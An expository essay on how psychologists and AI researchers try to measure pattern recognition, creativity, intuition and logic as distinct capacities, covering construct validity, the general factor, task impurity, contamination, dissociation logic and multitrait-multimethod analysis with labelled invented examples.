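# Testing pattern recognition, creativity, intuition and logic as separate capacities in AI systems

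## What it means to test a single mental capacity

Psychologists have measured mental abilities in people for more than a century, and AI researchers now borrow their methods, mostly to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who want to know whether such a system is generally intelligent often split the question into whether it can recognise patterns, create, judge by intuition and reason logically. Each of these is a capacity, an ability that a system is supposed to have and that should show up across many different tasks. A score is only a count of right answers on one test, so most of the difficulty lies in working out from scores which capacities a system has.

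### One puzzle, several routes to the answer

Many intelligence tests include puzzles like this one. A page shows a triangle, a square and a pentagon in a row, followed by an empty box. Below the row are four candidates for the box: a circle, a square, a hexagon and a star. According to the answer key, the hexagon is right.

Test-takers can choose the hexagon for different reasons and get the same point. One notices that each shape has one side more than the last. Another never finds that rule and works by elimination: the circle has no straight sides, the square has already appeared and the star has dents. A third feels that the hexagon belongs there but cannot say why. A fourth remembers the answer from solving the same puzzle last year, and a fifth guesses, which works one time in four. Someone who answers "square", on the theory that the row climbs to five sides and then comes back down,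 gets no point, even though that rule fits the three shapes as well as the official one does and took some invention to find.

The score sheet does not show which route a system took to its answer. Most tests of AI systems have the same limitation because they are behavioural, meaning that the examiner scores only what the system does, without looking inside it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) accept this limitation on purpose so that the same tests can be used on systems that work in quite different ways. A high score therefore leaves open how the system reached its answers, which is part of what words like "logic" and "intuition" describe.

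Psychologists call the unobserved quality that a test is meant to measure a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and compared it with temperature. People first knew temperature only as the feeling that some objects are hotter than others, and it was not obvious that a mercury column measured that feeling. They came to accept it because its readings roughly agreed with what they felt, different observers read it alike, and it revealed regularities, such as samples of the same substance melting at nearly the same reading. Later a theory of moving particles explained why it worked. Trust in a test of logical inference would have to come in a similar way, from many results that make sense together, because nobody can observe the capacity directly and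 compare it with the score.

AI testing falls short of that standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions researchers use to compare language models. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers presenting the benchmarks offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended.

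Another problem with the shape puzzle is that every way of solving it takes more than one capacity. The test-taker has to see the shapes properly, understand what an empty box is for and keep the row in mind. Every task draws on several capacities at once, so no score reflects only one, a problem known as task impurity. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) gave what has become the standard account of it. Executive functions are the control processes people use to switch between tasks or hold back a habitual response. They always operate on something else, such as words or pictures, so a person can do badly on a test of control because they have trouble with the words or pictures. *Executive functions* (Diamond, 2020) gives the example of a child who fails a memory task because of weak impulse control, even though the child's memory is fine.

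Impurity also makes it hard to agree on what a test measures. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Miyake and colleagues found that different researchers had described it as a measure of mental set shifting, inhibition, flexibility, problem solving and categorisation, and that nobody had tested these descriptions independently. They also point out that scores on two tests of the same capacity may correlate only weakly if one test uses language and the other uses pictures. A weak correlation alone is therefore poor evidence that two capacities are separate.

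Tests for language models can also measure more than one ability. GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, is often cited as a measure of reasoning, but Bean and colleagues observe that a model needs reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic to do well on it. GSM8K's developers gave their own model a calculator so that its score would not depend on arithmetic. Others who use the benchmark may not do this, in which case their scores measure something slightly different. About a fifth of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review also require answers in a particular format, which is difficult for some models for reasons unrelated to the question.

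One partial remedy is a battery, a set of tests given together so that the examiner can compare the scores and locate the source of a failure, which no single test could do. If a system fails the shape puzzle and also fails to name the shapes, the trouble probably lies in its vision. If it names them correctly and solves the same puzzle when the examiner describes the shapes in words, the trouble lies somewhere between recognizing the shapes and reasoning about them.

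### How a language model takes a test

Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. When an examiner types in a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of the randomness, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so a careful examiner repeats the test.

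Most current models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before giving an answer. The model computes each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so it can work out part of a problem and build on the result. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model may write and compute before answering. On the shape puzzle the setting will hardly matter, but on a long proof the same model may fail at low effort and succeed at high effort. A score therefore describes a model at a particular setting, and a test meant to capture first impressions may make sense only at some settings. Access to tools can also change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test about historical events, which becomes a test of searching if the system can search the internet.

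Like the test-taker who remembered the hexagon, an AI model may have seen test items before, and this is a much bigger problem in AI testing. Contamination means that test items or their solutions have appeared in a model's training data. When researchers tried models on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, scores fell significantly, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. This can happen without cheating, because public test items spread across the web and end up in the training text, along with partial answers and closely related questions. Years of effort to do better on one well-known benchmark have a similar effect, since researchers keep the methods that suit that benchmark.

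Schools know this as teaching to the test. In the data, performance on the one test rises out of line with performance on related tests, as Kyllonen describes in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*. The usual precaution, which Burnell and colleagues recommend, is to keep the test items private so that a model can't have seen the exact questions. This helps less when the model has seen thousands of questions of the same type, because changing the colour of a triangle, a square and a pentagon hardly makes a new problem.

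Scores near the maximum also spoil a measurement, a problem called the ceiling effect. If one model gets 97 questions out of 100 right and another gets 98, they differ by a single question, which may itself contain a mistake. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats scores above 90% as the zone in which a benchmark no longer separates models, and measures its remaining usefulness by the spread of scores among models released around the same time. Evidence about whether capacities are distinct consists largely of correlations, which need scores that vary. If every model gets full marks in logic, the results cannot show whether logic goes together with creativity. The same problem arises when a test is so hard that every model scores zero.

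### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *General Intelligence*, published in 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman measured this tendency at a small preparatory school. He took the boys' examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics and their ranking in music. He also played them 48 pairs of tones and had them write down which tone was higher. He then computed the correlation between each pair of measures, which is 1 when two sets of results rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no such relation. The correlation was 0.83 between classics and French, 0.70 between classics and mathematics, and 0.65 between French and the tone test. All fifteen correlations were positive. Surprisingly, the music ranking correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with the tone test (0.40).

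Spearman's explanation was that all these activities are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function". If two subjects share only this common factor, their correlation should equal the product of each subject's correlation with the factor. Spearman put those correlations at 0.92 for French and 0.86 for mathematics, which predicts a correlation of 0.79 between the two subjects. He observed 0.67, or about 0.78 after correcting for the unreliability of the examinations. English and mathematics fit less closely, with 0.77 predicted and about 0.72 found.

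These were about thirty boys at one school, and Spearman's corrections were rough enough to produce one correlation of 1.04, although correlations cannot exceed 1. Spearman himself wrote that the law needed a far broader basis before anyone accepted it. Later researchers supplied that basis by finding the same pattern of positive correlations in many other test batteries. The single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the agreement among the scores is now called the general factor, or g. According to Kyllonen, it accounts for 30 to 70% of the variation between people on any given test.

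*Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) distinguishes g as a statistical factor, which anyone can compute from a table of test scores, from whatever brain mechanism produces it, which nobody has yet identified. There may not be a single mechanism. On a rival account that goes back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson in 1916, each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and test scores correlate because the samples overlap. Task impurity alone would then be enough to produce a general factor, even if there were no general ability.

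Test scores also depend on more than g. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to a larger group of students and found evidence for narrower abilities, among them verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation and reasoning. Later work reconciled the two findings by arranging abilities in levels. In a 1993 book, John Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of test data and arrived at three levels, with g at the top, a handful of broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. His model was combined with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which has roughly 8 to 10 broad abilities and about 80 narrow ones. The shape puzzle would fall under induction, a narrow ability within fluid reasoning, which is the broad ability to solve new problems that learned knowledge and habits do not settle. A person's score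 on the puzzle depends on all three levels, plus whatever is peculiar to that puzzle.

The name "Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory" suggests more agreement between Horn and Carroll than there was. McGrew, who worked with both, reports that a test developer brokered the label in 1999 for practical reasons, and that Horn never believed that g was a real ability. Carroll leaned towards believing it was, but conceded in print that it might be a mathematical artefact.

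### Why anyone wants separate scores

The most practical reason to report several scores, even when one captures so much, is that they show a developer what to fix. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned the CHC model into a battery of tests for AI systems, with ten components worth ten points each. GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, scored 57 out of 100, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new information in long-term memory.

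Another reason to test a single capacity is prediction. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has tried the test, and can do so only through a construct such as anxiety. A company that wants to give an AI system a new kind of job has the same problem. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long, multi-step tasks, which sounds right, but they acknowledge that researchers have not yet established such links between capacities and real work.

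Claims of general intelligence are claims about breadth, so an average score cannot support them, because a very high score in one area can make up for a failure in another. To assess breadth, Burnell and colleagues propose a cognitive profile, which compares a system's scores on several capacities with those of a human sample. In their view, a system that falls below the human median on even one of their ten faculties would probably fail at some things that most people can do.

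Kyllonen cites critics of the CHC model who argue that profiles of separate scores are often unjustified even for people, because the general factor dominates and the individual scores are not reliable enough to tell apart. Finding out whether this is also true of AI systems requires data from those systems, because the human hierarchy summarises how people differ from one another.

Psychologists dispute the meaning of all four words in the opening question, so these definitions are provisional. Pattern recognition is the ability to find a regularity in examples and apply it to a new case, as the test-taker who counted sides did. Logical inference is the ability to work out what must be true if certain statements are true; elimination is a simple form of it. Creative generation is the ability to produce things that are both new and good of their kind, which the person who answered "square"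 arguably did. Intuitive judgement is the ability to reach a sound answer quickly, without working through explicit steps. It is the hardest of the four to test, because the definition depends on the absence of those steps, and a behavioural test records only the answer and perhaps the time it took.

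## Whether the four words name four capacities

Everyday terms such as pattern recognition, creativity, intuition and logic can mislead test builders in two ways. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names differ. According to Wikipedia, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy in 1904 and Truman Kelley later named the pair. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) quotes the psychologist Jack Block, who complained in 1995 that both waste scientific time. He wrote that jingles suggest "agreements that do not exist" and that jangles lead researchers to reinvent old constructs under new labels.

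Names alone do not show which pairs are jangles. *Jingle-jangle fallacies*, an encyclopedia entry, gives tests of emotional intelligence as an example, implying that they measure something psychologists had already named. But Kyllonen considers emotional intelligence a distinct ability, citing a study in which it emerged as a separate factor when researchers tested it alongside fluid reasoning, verbal knowledge and other abilities from the CHC model. A reasonable first check for the four everyday words is to see where researchers placed them when trying to list all the important mental abilities.

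### Where two taxonomies place the four words

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on the basic eight. This list and the CHC model treat the four words quite differently.

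| Everyday word | DeepMind's ten faculties | CHC model |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | Split between perception, learning, reasoning and problem solving | Fluid reasoning for finding rules; visual and auditory processing for recognising shapes and sounds |
| Logic | Reasoning | Fluid reasoning |
| Creativity | Left out, with related abilities under executive functions, memory and problem solving | Broad retrieval ability, next to verbal fluency |
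| Intuition | No place | No place |

Of the four words, only logic clearly matches a category in both lists. DeepMind's list splits pattern recognition across several faculties: recognising an object is part of perception, forming a category from examples is part of learning, and generalising from observations is part of reasoning. Finding a pattern and using it on a new problem falls under problem solving, where Burnell and colleagues call it fluid reasoning. The faculty named "generation" covers only carrying out an output, such as producing a grammatical sentence or moving a robot arm. It differs from creativity because it leaves out deciding what to produce.

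Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave out creativity. They argue that the quality of a creative product is highly subjective and depends on the field, especially when the product has entirely new features. They also note that novelty and quality may just be general features of intelligent behaviour. They prefer to test processes that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking.

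In the CHC model, finding a rule in a number series (induction) and solving a syllogism (deduction) both count as fluid reasoning. Creativity belongs to broad retrieval ability, which also covers tasks like listing four-letter words that begin with S and end with N. Creativity tests in this tradition are fluency tests with more complex ideas. In one, people give as many plausible answers as they can to "What would happen if we didn't have to eat?" Kyllonen reports the objection that recalling knowledge and producing ideas are quite different functions, and only the second is creative. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the CHC arrangement in their battery for AI systems, which puts the rapid production of ideas under memory retrieval and has no component for creativity or intuition.

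The CHC model groups abilities whose scores rise and fall together across people. Induction and deduction share a heading because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, but they could still be different operations. The grouping also depends on which tests researchers happened to give. A rival model, which fits some data sets slightly better, divides abilities below the general factor into verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities, none of which matches any of the four words. Kyllonen quotes one of its architects, Wendy Johnson, who cited task impurity in conceding that her model had not found nature's real divisions any better than Carroll's had.

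DeepMind's list has a different weakness. It leaves aside how a system reaches its answers, which rules out intuition, because people call an answer intuitive based on how it was reached. Yet Burnell and colleagues also write that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning. A behavioural test cannot enforce that condition, because it concerns how the system reaches an answer.

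### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known attempt to show that intuition is not a separate capacity. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he imagines an expert cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers promptly and says that she has no rules for such things, only intuition and experience. Simon argues that the situation provides a cue that gives her access to information in her memory, and that this information contains the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he concludes. People recognise a friend's face in the same way, without being able to list the features they recognised.

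If Simon is right, intuition and pattern recognition are at least partly a jangle. Chess offers a good check because researchers can measure the quality of the first move that comes to a player's mind. Gobet and Chassy's review, *Expertise and Intuition*, reports that strong players' first moves are usually good enough. One grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. Performance in speed chess, at about five seconds a move, has a correlation of 0.9 (81% shared variance) with ratings from standard chess, at about three minutes a move. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* found that when a top grandmaster played half a dozen grandmasters at once, and so had little time to look ahead, he played only slightly below his usual strength.

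These results show that strong players need little time. They are weaker evidence about how players use that time, since five seconds is enough for a short calculation, and the correlation would also be high if the best players simply calculated faster. Memory experiments give better evidence. Masters can reconstruct a position from a real game almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. When an experimenter places the pieces at random, masters have only a small advantage over weaker players, so most of their advantage in real positions must come from familiar arrangements.

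The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart objected that a chess position contains several familiar groups of pieces that may each suggest a different move, and that Simon never explained how the player picks one. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot objected that intuition also combines old elements into new solutions.

A program called CHUMP partly answers the Dreyfus brothers. It learned which moves masters had played when certain groups of pieces were on the board. In a new position, each group it recognised counted as a vote for the moves associated with it, weighted by how often the program had seen that pairing. CHUMP could therefore settle on one move without looking ahead. It played badly, although it did better in positions that called for general judgement than in tactical ones, where exact calculation matters more. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*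 (2022) found that less skilled human players were similarly more vulnerable in tactics than in strategy, especially under time pressure.

Simon held that a master in a tournament combines recognition with a good deal of analysis, so CHUMP's weak play does not refute him. Gobet and Chassy also point out that the program had learned only a small part of what chess experts know. Their answer to de Groot is that experts store templates, which are patterns with a fixed core and open slots for details that vary. A player can then recognise a type of position without having seen that exact position before. This seems to me to answer only part of de Groot's objection, because filling slots in a known pattern is only a modest kind of invention.

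Simon's account holds up fairly well for chess, but it doesn't establish that intuition and pattern recognition are the same capacity, because "pattern recognition" refers to different things. Simon means recognising a pattern that the expert has already stored. In the shape puzzle, a newcomer has no stored pattern to recognise and must find the rule. A system could be excellent at recognising stored patterns and poor at finding new rules.

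Some writing about AI conflates these meanings. In *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) cite Simon and put intuition, pattern recognition and language models in one column of a table, and reasoning and conventional programming in the other. They describe the comparison with human thinking as a metaphor, but it fits current models poorly because most of them write a chain of thought before they answer.

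### Induction, deduction and abduction

Solving the shape puzzle by counting sides involves both pattern recognition and logic. The solver first infers from the three shapes that each shape in the sequence has one more side than the last. This is induction, which draws a general conclusion from particular cases. The solver then infers from that rule and the pentagon's five sides that the missing shape has six. This is deduction, which draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are.

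A fourth shape could show that the rule was wrong, but no new information can overturn the deduction as long as both premises hold.

Abduction is inference to the best explanation of some facts. Kyllonen gives an example from a retired version of the GRE, an American entrance examination for graduate study. Freezing food takes energy, so many people keep their freezers half empty and use them only for food that was frozen when they bought it. Yet half-empty freezers often consume more energy than full ones. One plausible explanation is that warm air enters whenever someone opens the door, and a half-empty freezer has more air to cool again. Burnell and colleagues distinguish abduction from induction by its creation of a new hypothesis. An inductive rule extends what the cases already show, while the freezer explanation introduces doors and air, which the question doesn't mention.

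Burnell and colleagues count deduction, induction and abduction as reasoning. But induction is also almost exactly what people usually mean by pattern recognition, so a test of "pattern recognition" and a test of "reasoning" may both be tests of induction. Restricting "logic" to deduction removes this overlap and makes the answers easy to mark, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call logical thinking. For example, a detective who works out from muddy boots where a visitor has been is using abduction.

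### Creativity as a property of products

The two conditions for creativity, being new and being good of its kind, concern the product and how it compares with what already exists, not how the maker arrived at it. A mathematician may find a new proof in which every step is a deduction, a cook may get a new dish by recombining old ones, and a chemist may get a new glue by accident. If creativity is a property of products, a proof can be both logical and creative, so asking which of the two it came from is a bad question.

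An examiner cannot always judge creativity from the product alone. If two students hand in the same elegant proof, but one invented it and the other remembered it from a book, most people would call only the inventor creative. To judge a model's output this way, the examiner would need to know what was in its training data.

Creativity is hard to place in a taxonomy. Burnell and colleagues are right that a correct answer to any unfamiliar problem is in some sense new and good, so defining creativity that way would make it part of nearly every capacity. Testing components such as fluency or flexibility avoids this problem, but a person can score well on them by producing thirty different ideas, none of them good.

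The four words describe different aspects of an act of thinking, so all four can apply to the same act. "Logic" describes how a conclusion relates to its premises, "intuition" how someone arrived at an answer, "creativity" the result, and "pattern recognition" usually the kind of problem. Suppose a chess master glances at a position and sees a sacrifice that nobody has played before and that forces checkmate. She recognised a familiar weakness in the king's defences, she cannot say how she found the move, the move is new and good, and the checkmate follows from the rules.

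### Sorting tasks by what they demand

A behavioural test gives the examiner a task and an answer to look at, so it makes sense to sort the tasks and leave the mental processes open. The four words then correspond to four demands:

- Find a regularity. The task supplies examples and the answer depends on a rule that covers them, as in a number series.
- Derive what must follow. The task supplies premises that guarantee the answer, as in a syllogism.
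- Produce something new and fitting. Many answers are acceptable and someone has to judge them, as with the question about not having to eat.
- Judge without derivable grounds. The available information does not settle the answer, but something outside the task can check it later, as when a doctor estimates from a first impression which patients will get worse.

An examiner can apply this approach without knowing how a system works. It places induction clearly under the first demand, and it separates finding a rule from judging by experience, which are both called "pattern recognition".

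The freezer question does not fit under any one of the four words, because it calls for creativity, logic and intuition, and none of these is obviously the main demand. Someone who answers it in their own words needs creativity to produce an explanation that the question does not contain. They need logic to derive from that explanation that a half-empty freezer would use more energy. Several explanations may pass that check, and choosing the likeliest takes intuition because the stated facts do not settle the choice.

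The original examination offered five possible explanations to choose from, so test-takers didn't have to produce their own. Kyllonen notes that deduction might be enough to solve the item in that format. In the open format, he observes, it overlaps with broad retrieval ability, the part of the CHC model that contains creativity. The same freezer question can therefore test different capacities depending on the answer format.

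A further problem with the fourth demand is that whether grounds are derivable depends on who is taking the test. Chess textbooks treat the ending of king and queen against king and rook as elementary. Computers have worked it out completely, and Gobet and Chassy report a comparison of grandmasters' play with the resulting databases. Even world-class players made so many mistakes that they took four times as long to win, on average, as the best line of play. The computer could derive the best move in each position, while the grandmasters had to rely partly on judgement. Similarly, the same task may require judgement from a language model at a low reasoning-effort setting but be solvable by derivation at a high one.

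The labels therefore describe what a task demands in a particular format, under particular limits and from a particular kind of test-taker. Within those conditions they are usually clear enough to be useful, and a designer can avoid items like the open freezer question or record them as mixed. But four kinds of demand don't establish four separate capacities, since one general ability might meet them all. Only scores from many systems could show whether it does.

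### Whether to keep the everyday words

There is a good case for dropping the four words. "Pattern recognition" covers at least the recognition of familiar things and the discovery of new rules, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other. Four scores side by side would also suggest four separate parts of a whole, when the same success at induction might be counted twice, as pattern recognition and as logic. Narrower terms are also more useful to a developer, because "fails to induce rules from pictures" identifies a problem to fix much more clearly than "weak at pattern recognition".

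Technical vocabulary does not remove the confusion, and new terms would add more names for the same capacities. "Concept formation" is a kind of learning in DeepMind's taxonomy, but it is the name of a fluid reasoning test in the Woodcock-Johnson, a commercial battery built on the CHC model. "Fluid reasoning" is a broad ability that includes induction in the CHC model, while in DeepMind's list it is a form of problem solving that draws on induction, which belongs to another faculty.

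People use these everyday words when they ask about general intelligence, which is a stronger reason to keep them. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system is creative or has good intuition will find neither trait among the ten components of Hendrycks and colleagues' battery or DeepMind's ten faculties. If researchers drop the words because they are hard to define, other people will still answer that question, but without defining the terms.

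I think the four words are worth keeping as names for questions, provided that every score comes with a statement of what the task demands, its format and its time or effort limit. If a model does well on number series at its lowest effort setting, the examiner can report that it finds numerical rules with little computation. To call this "intuition", the examiner would need further evidence, such as good judgements on problems where no rule settles the answer.

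## How a test can isolate one capacity

Scores on a task designed to test logic may depend on something else. A single task cannot show which capacity determined the score, because it may draw on several at once, a problem called task impurity. Every method for isolating a capacity therefore relies on a comparison. The examiner can compare two versions of a task, two systems, one system before and after a change, or several tests in different formats.

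### Matched pairs

Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, trace the practice of comparing versions of a task to the nineteenth-century scientist Franciscus Donders. He measured how quickly people reacted to a signal, both when they only had to react and when they also had to make a choice. He took the difference as the time needed for choosing.

With language models, examiners usually subtract scores instead of times. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right when the answer follows from the premises in one step, and 70% when it takes three steps. The 20-point gap may reflect both longer inference and longer reading, because the three-step questions contain more text. To separate the two, the examiner can add irrelevant sentences to the one-step questions until they are as long as the three-step ones. If the one-step score drops to 85%, length seems to account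 for 5 points of the gap and inference for 15. This is only an estimate, because the model now also has to ignore the irrelevant sentences.

Subtracting the score on one version of a test from the score on another isolates a capacity only if the versions differ in nothing else that affects the score. This is hard to ensure with language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically. A careful designer therefore needs some edits that change how much the test demands of the capacity and others that don't.

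*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) used two kinds of edit to test language models that grade texts. A good judge should keep its verdict when only the style changes and revise it when a small edit changes the quality it is supposed to assess. Judges that were stable under stylistic edits, scoring 0.945 on average, scored only 0.319 for sensitivity to real changes, a weakness that stylistic edits alone would not have revealed.

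In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied subtraction to something close to intuition. They trained models to predict human verdicts, such as which academic papers won prizes and which jokes got the most votes. Some models could use only criteria that can be written down, as instructions or code, while others also learned directly from the texts. The stated criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in fields such as mathematics and law, but only 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The remainder might be taste that people share but cannot put into words, or it might include criteria that nobody thought of. The researchers estimated how much such missing criteria could add, but they still call the remainder a "gap" and do not claim it is tacit knowledge.

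Subtraction also makes scores less reliable, because it removes most of what the two versions of a task have in common and keeps the noise from both. Reliability is the agreement between a test and an equivalent repeat of it, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the two versions each have a reliability of 0.80, correlate at 0.70 and have equally spread scores, the reliability of the difference is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.33.

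*Task-General Efficiency of Evidence Accumulation as a Computationally Defined Neurocognitive Trait* reports this problem in people. In a large sample, difference scores from different tasks were almost unrelated. The proposed explanation is that one general efficiency drives performance on both versions of each task, so subtracting one score from the other removes what distinguishes people. Matched pairs are therefore better for showing that a demand lowers scores on average than for ranking systems by how well they meet it.

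### Dissociation

A system that passes a logic test and fails a creativity test shows a dissociation, which may only mean that the creativity test is harder. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, quotes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This does not show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words, since rare words are harder to read.

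A double dissociation adds a second case with the reverse pattern. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, learned new material normally after a head injury but could recall only the first of two digits. Most theorists at the time believed information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM's case fits that theory, but KF's does not. One task being harder than the other cannot explain both cases, because each patient failed at the task the other could do.

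Not every reversal is good evidence, however. In this invented example, both pairs of models appear to show a double dissociation:

| | Logic score | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 70 |
| Model B | 20 | 40 |
| Model C | 90 | 40 |
| Model D | 50 | 85 |

Model A is better at logic than at creativity, and model B is better at creativity than at logic. But A beats B on both tests, so B may just have less of some shared resource. If creativity scores fall steadily as that resource shrinks, while logic scores hold up and then drop sharply, one resource is enough to produce all four scores. Models C and D each beat the other on one test. No single resource can explain that if having more of it never lowers either score. This stricter pattern is especially important for AI systems because, as Kearns points out, size predicts language models' performance so strongly that estimates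 of their capacities tend to become estimates of size.

A single trait can produce a crossover, in which each of two models beats the other on one of two tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared benchmarks that reward a model for refusing harmful requests with benchmarks that penalise it for refusing too much. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. A cautious model and a permissive one would therefore show a crossover, although the difference in caution alone could explain it. Logic and creativity might trade off similarly if a setting that makes a model's word choices more random also makes its ideas more original and its deductions less accurate.

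Kadlec and van Rooij favour a stronger pattern called reversed association, in which two scores rise together across some cases and move in opposite directions across others. A shared resource alone would always move the scores together, and caution alone would always move them in opposite directions, so producing both patterns requires at least two processes.

Two processes can be part of the same system. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts. Each can eat what the other cannot, yet both foods go through the same digestive system, apart from a few chemical details. Back-up strategies can also produce this pattern. Someone with an injured right hand can't write on a blackboard but can still pick fruit with the left. Someone with injured legs can't pick fruit but can still write from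 a chair. Before the injuries, both tasks used the legs and the right hand.

*Systemic neuropsychology* adds that double dissociations can appear in artificial neural networks without clearly separable parts. Language models are also neural networks, so this objection applies directly to them. Davies accepts that a double dissociation never proves that two systems are separate. In his view, it supports whichever theory best explains all the evidence, as KF's case did for theories of memory.

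### Selective manipulation

An examiner can also change one system and see which scores change. If a change aimed at logic lowers the logic score but barely affects the creativity score, the two tests probably depend on partly different things. The psychologist Saul Sternberg developed this reasoning for studies of people. With a language model, the change could be a hint, a different reasoning-effort setting, extra training or damage to part of the network. AGC-Bench, a test of creative generation discussed later, also uses manipulations.

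The method depends on showing that a score did not change, which is harder than showing that it did. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* discusses five studies of people's judgements about their own performance or awareness. In four of them, researchers treated an effect as zero only because it was not statistically significant. Suppose a model gets 70% on one set of 100 creativity questions before a change, and 70% on another set afterwards. The 95% margin of error for the difference is about 13 points, so a substantial fall could have gone unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,000 questions in each set. The examiner should decide in advance how small a change is negligible, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

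A score may also stay the same because the test is insensitive, for example due to a ceiling effect. A second manipulation that changes the creativity score but not the logic score would rule this out.

Researchers can also mistake general damage to a model for the loss of one capacity. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) disabled up to 2% of the units in language models, choosing those most associated with two types of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Scores on a clinical language test fell as the damage increased, but they also fell when the researchers disabled the same number of units at random. A lower score after targeted damage therefore doesn't by itself show that the damage was selective. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026)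 recommends the stricter control of comparing different kinds of damage that reduce a model's general ability to predict text by the same amount.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) avoids damaging models by using ones that lack a component from the start. For example, it suggests comparing models trained only on text with models trained on speech to study whether spelling and sound have separate routes in reading. But these models also differ in their training data, which brings back the problem of matched pairs.

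### Separating capacity from format

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to find out how much of a score comes from the format of the test. They described every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of the quality it is meant to measure and the procedure it uses. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two capacities by at least two methods and correlate all the scores.

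Suppose that a researcher tests many AI systems on logic and creativity, each by multiple choice and by open answers that a judge scores. The multiple-choice creativity test might ask which of four ideas is the most original. These are invented results, with each test's reliability in brackets:

| | Logic, multiple choice | Creativity, multiple choice | Logic, open | Creativity, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
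| Logic, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Creativity, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Logic, open | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Creativity, open | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske's most basic requirement is convergent validity, meaning that different tests of the same capacity correlate. Here the two logic tests correlate at 0.35, as do the two creativity tests, so there is some convergence. Discriminant validity requires tests of different capacities to correlate less than tests of the same capacity do. The 0.35 exceeds the 0.20 between tests that share neither capacity nor format, but it is only half the 0.70 between logic and creativity tests in the same format, so the tests fail this stricter comparison. Campbell and Fiske also look for the same pattern of correlations among capacities in every format, which takes at least three capacities to check.

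The correlation between two tests is 0.20 when they differ in both capacity and format, 0.35 when they share only a capacity, and 0.70 when they share only a format, so these tests mostly measure format. Agreement from a shared format or judge is called a method effect. It could arise here if some systems are good at eliminating options and others write in a style that the judge rates highly. A researcher who used only multiple choice would see 0.70 and conclude that logic and creativity are nearly the same ability, while one who tested logic by multiple choice and creativity by open answers would see 0.20 and conclude that they are almost unrelated.

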